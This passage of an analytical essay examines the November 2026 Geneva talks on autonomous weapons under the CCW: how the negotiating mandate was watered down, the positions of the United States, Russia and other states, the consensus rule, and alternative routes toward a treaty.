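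Early in the week, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. The bargaining then continued in private. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but he describes the sequence of drafts in detail.

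| Time | Proposed task for the experts | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | None yet |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments | Square brackets, which mark disputed text, around every operative part |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly restates existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
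| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | No longer necessarily a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions | Legal status left open |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" both removed |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5:00 on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

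Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. To diplomats, states that agree to negotiate are conceding that they need a new text and intend to adopt one. Russia holds that existing law needs no additions. In September it had asked for a group that would "remain a forum for discussions".

The verb "elaborate" may weaken the mandate less than the treaty's supporters fear, because diplomats often use it for writing treaties. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But that resolution stated that the result would be a convention, while the Geneva mandate leaves the result open. The mandate also no longer includes the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", so the experts need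 not ban or limit anything.

The CCW also offers a more hopeful precedent. In 2002 its parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, without specifying its legal status, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. The same could happen with autonomous weapons if the United States and Russia changed their minds.

The experts will resume in 2027 and have until 2028 to finish. They will probably begin by arguing over whether the September elements count as their first draft, and whether states may reintroduce what they lost that month. If the experts agree on a text, the CCW parties must still decide by consensus whether to make it a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on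 AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

Fihn seems closer to the truth. The new task is a little more ambitious, since the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the opponents gave up almost nothing to get this mandate, and they can block every later step.

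### The American case against a treaty

The United States has told the Secretary-General that the law of war already provides the rules for autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. For example, commanders may not send a drone to attack vehicles in a busy town if it cannot distinguish a bus from a troop carrier.

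*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports further arguments from a working paper that Washington submitted on 4 November 2026. Washington argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. It also argued that states can adopt voluntary rules faster than a treaty and update them more easily as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate set of rules for the countries that ratified it. It therefore proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding document.

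The paper also argues that autonomy can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack it. The United States made this case at greater length in 2018 in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, which drew on existing practice such as munitions that deactivate themselves. Suppose an army fires an ordinary shell at a crossroads where it has seen a tank. The shell will land there even if the tank has left and a bus has arrived. A munition that can recognise a tank might find no target and destroy itself over an empty field.

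This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on what the autonomous weapon is compared with. An autonomous munition may well be safer than unguided artillery, but it is less clearly safer than a piloted drone, whose operator could also see the bus. The benefit also depends on what the owner programs the weapon to attack. In Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian reconstruction is right, someone had sent the drone to a petrol station. The argument does not count against the ICRC's narrower proposal, which would still allow munitions that find and attack tanks.

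The claim that existing law is enough is weaker. The ICRC thinks that law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Lawyers still disagree about basic matters, such as when operators must verify a target. The American delegation itself said in September that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply. Either guidelines or a treaty could meet that need, but it shows that present law leaves important questions open.

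### What other governments want

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Like the United States, it believes that autonomous weapons can make war less harmful. It accepts that humans must control the weapons but wants each state to choose how. Israel stressed that the September report did not settle the nature of any future instrument and that it was ready to continue discussions. Reuters lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the governments that consider existing law sufficient.

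India wants to give the experts plenty of time, though it does not reject rules in principle. Its ambassador warned against stigmatising new technologies and asked other governments to recognise that states "inhabit different security realities". India has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders, which makes its caution understandable. According to Le Poidevin, India and Turkey support the American preference for something closer to guidelines.

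China sounds more favourable. It supports the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But it also wants a definition so narrow that it might exclude most weapons in service, and a ban based on that definition would require China to give up little.

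Ukraine's position is less clear. Its defence ministry officially requires a human to verify each target, while its forces test systems that select targets themselves. It was not among the five states that voted against negotiations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*'s account of the conference mentions Ukraine with other European and NATO states, separately from the seven that wanted a one-year deadline. Ukraine probably has more reason than most states to avoid a rule that would bind it but not Russia.

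The larger European states favour negotiations but are flexible about the result. France said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work with others on one that everyone could support. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument". Shortly before the Review Conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany were proposing to leave the legal status of the result open. Britain emphasised preserving the consensus in September and did not join the 50-state appeal in October. Norway and Switzerland want a binding agreement but would combine it with voluntary guidelines.

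The governments that most want a treaty are mainly small and middle powers. Austria told the September meeting that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues, and that ten years of talks had produced a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. New Zealand argued that binding rules would set common standards and last longer. Panama doubted that more talks without a mandate to negotiate were worth the money, and suggested at most five days of meetings if states insisted on them.

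### How much does the consensus rule explain?

The CCW has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. Even if each had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none would object would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. In practice, objections come mostly from a few governments with a stake in the weapons, and other governments that oppose a decision can stay silent and let them block it.

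The consensus rule clearly affected the outcome in November. The conference would very probably have adopted something like Schialer's draft by majority vote. The CCW's record also looks poor. Its last protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing up explosives after a war, and the parties have not agreed on new limits on a type of weapon since the 1990s. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

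Consensus lets any state block a text, but the parties still agreed under that rule to the ban on blinding lasers, the 2003 protocol and the September report. A state also needs a reason to block a text, and the major powers gave up little by accepting the laser ban.

A majority vote would also not have bound the opponents. The United States and Russia could have stayed outside the new protocol, as they have with the ban on landmines. Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding agreement could hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons did not join. For this reason, India, Japan and South Korea also want to keep the talks in the CCW. The consensus rule is the immediate reason there is no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but removing it would probably lead to a treaty that the opponents don't sign.

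### Military value

Both armies in the Ukraine war have a strong reason to let drones finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. Other armed forces are reaching the same conclusion. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a memo dated nine days after the Review Conference ended sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. That date falls in the first of the Geneva experts' two years of work.

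The name is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the drones will have human pilots. Still, a government building a command around such systems is unlikely to accept limits on them before it knows what they can do. The American position reportedly hardened in 2026, which fits this explanation.

The timing of Russian and American opposition also shows that battlefield use cannot fully explain it. Russia argued against new rules for years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States already opposed a treaty in 2023. Both governments seem to have been protecting weapons they expected to want, as well as those they had.

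Some states that value these weapons still support talks. France and Germany, for example, called for negotiations while rearming. They may expect a treaty to permit most of what they plan to build, or they may have supported one partly because they knew others would block it. Their votes in Geneva and New York are consistent with either motive. A government's real position would become clear only if it had to decide whether to ratify a treaty.

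### Mistrust between rivals

In 2023 American officials feared that a treaty would hamper the countries that obeyed it, according to Breaking Defense. This concern is reasonable because it would be hard to check whether a rival was complying.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns for a treaty, replies that international tension need not prevent agreement. States negotiated both the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. But the NPT served both superpowers' interests, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Rivals can agree when they share an interest, but it is dangerous to rely on promises that nobody can check when they distrust each other.

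The talks between presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 provide some evidence on both sides. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

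If Bessent is right, the two governments agree on a principle close to the one campaigners want, but American diplomats were resisting a binding text in Geneva that same month. These positions are compatible because a spoken promise that humans will be "involved" lets each side decide what involvement means, whereas a treaty would let others dispute that side's interpretation. The two countries had also agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements might gradually reduce mistrust, but they do not limit any weapon.

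Mistrust is probably a smaller obstacle than military value. If fear of cheating were the main problem, the opponents would probably demand inspections, as the United States did in nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. Neither the American nor the Russian delegate asked for them in September. Russia argued that new rules were unnecessary, and the United States wanted to elaborate the existing ones.

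### Did the campaigners frame the issue badly?

The campaign has used the phrase "killer robots" since 2013. The phrase attracts attention, but critics think it evokes science fiction when the weapons are mostly drones, missiles and ship guns. India's warning about stigma and the American insistence that the weapons are not inherently indiscriminate are partly responses to this language.

There is little evidence that a different name would have changed the outcome. The campaign once demanded a ban on everything it called a killer robot, but it now wants to prohibit only weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Spain noted in September that support for combining prohibitions with regulations had grown. Russia still objected after this change, and the United States hardened its position.

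The language has probably helped with the public. In a survey published in October 2026, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, according to Løvold. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, and people can easily agree with "control" when the question mentions no military drawbacks. Even so, no government seems to fear losing an election over the subject.

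Campaigners have presented autonomous weapons mainly as a problem of human dignity and the law of war, which makes a treaty a sacrifice for the states that have them. This framing may have done more harm by giving less attention to the danger that these weapons will spread to armed groups, which worries the major powers too. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution did mention proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", but the argument in November was about prohibitions and restrictions on states. Nobody has really tested whether the United States and Russia would accept a narrow rule against supplying such groups, though both accepted one for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2004.

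### Ways round a veto

After the November conference, several campaigners said that states should look elsewhere. They have at least five options.

| Route | What it gains | States it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| A conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority can start it, and all states may attend | The United States, Russia and Israel, and perhaps India |
| The General Assembly | No veto, and every UN member takes part | The five that voted no, and some states that insist on the CCW |
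| A separate treaty conference | The strongest and clearest rules | Nearly all major makers and users, and probably states that fear Russia |
| Voluntary declarations | Speed and American support | Russia and China, as well as supporters of binding rules |
| A deal among the major powers | The states with the most advanced weapons | Smaller states, which would have no say in it |

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree. Stop Killer Robots reports that 66 parties have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, one more than the minimum, but some of them might hesitate to use a procedure designed to avoid Russia's objection. Panama suggested exploring this route in September. However, Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same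 way that states adopted the convention, which they did by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and claim a veto at the end.

Supporters of negotiations have the votes in the General Assembly, and talks there would include the roughly one-third of UN members that have never joined the CCW. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty without consensus. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it. But a vote cannot make a state join, and the United States has never ratified that treaty. Moving the talks could also divide the supporters. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against taking the subject outside the CCW. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

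A group of willing states could write a treaty at a separate conference, as happened with landmines. They would not have to weaken the text to satisfy Russia or the United States. The treaty could completely ban autonomous weapons that target people and put pressure on companies and banks in its member states. But the states that left the landmine treaty after 2024 would be unlikely to join, and without the main producers the treaty would do little to stop the weapons from spreading.

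In The Hague in 2023, the United States introduced a declaration on the military use of AI, with non-binding principles based on Pentagon policy. Governments can agree on voluntary declarations quickly and revise them when technology changes. But neither Russia nor China was among the early supporters, and governments face no penalty for ignoring their promises. Declarations could still be useful for sharing test methods and national rules on human control, and India and the United States have suggested such exchanges within the CCW.

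A deal among the major powers is the route closest to the origins of the NPT, which two rivals drafted before most other governments saw the text. The United States, China and Russia could agree to keep humans in control of certain attacks, or not to supply autonomous weapons to armed groups. An agreement between two or three governments would not need a vote in Geneva. The Shenzhen talks suggest that Washington and Beijing are willing to discuss the subject, though they have not yet put even the general principle that Bessent described in writing.

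Other governments would resent such a deal. The Philippines said in September that the great military powers should not be the main participants in these discussions, because autonomous weapons concern everyone. If the major powers later invited others to join, those governments would face a choice much like the one they faced in 1968 over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that this time many of them could build the weapon themselves.
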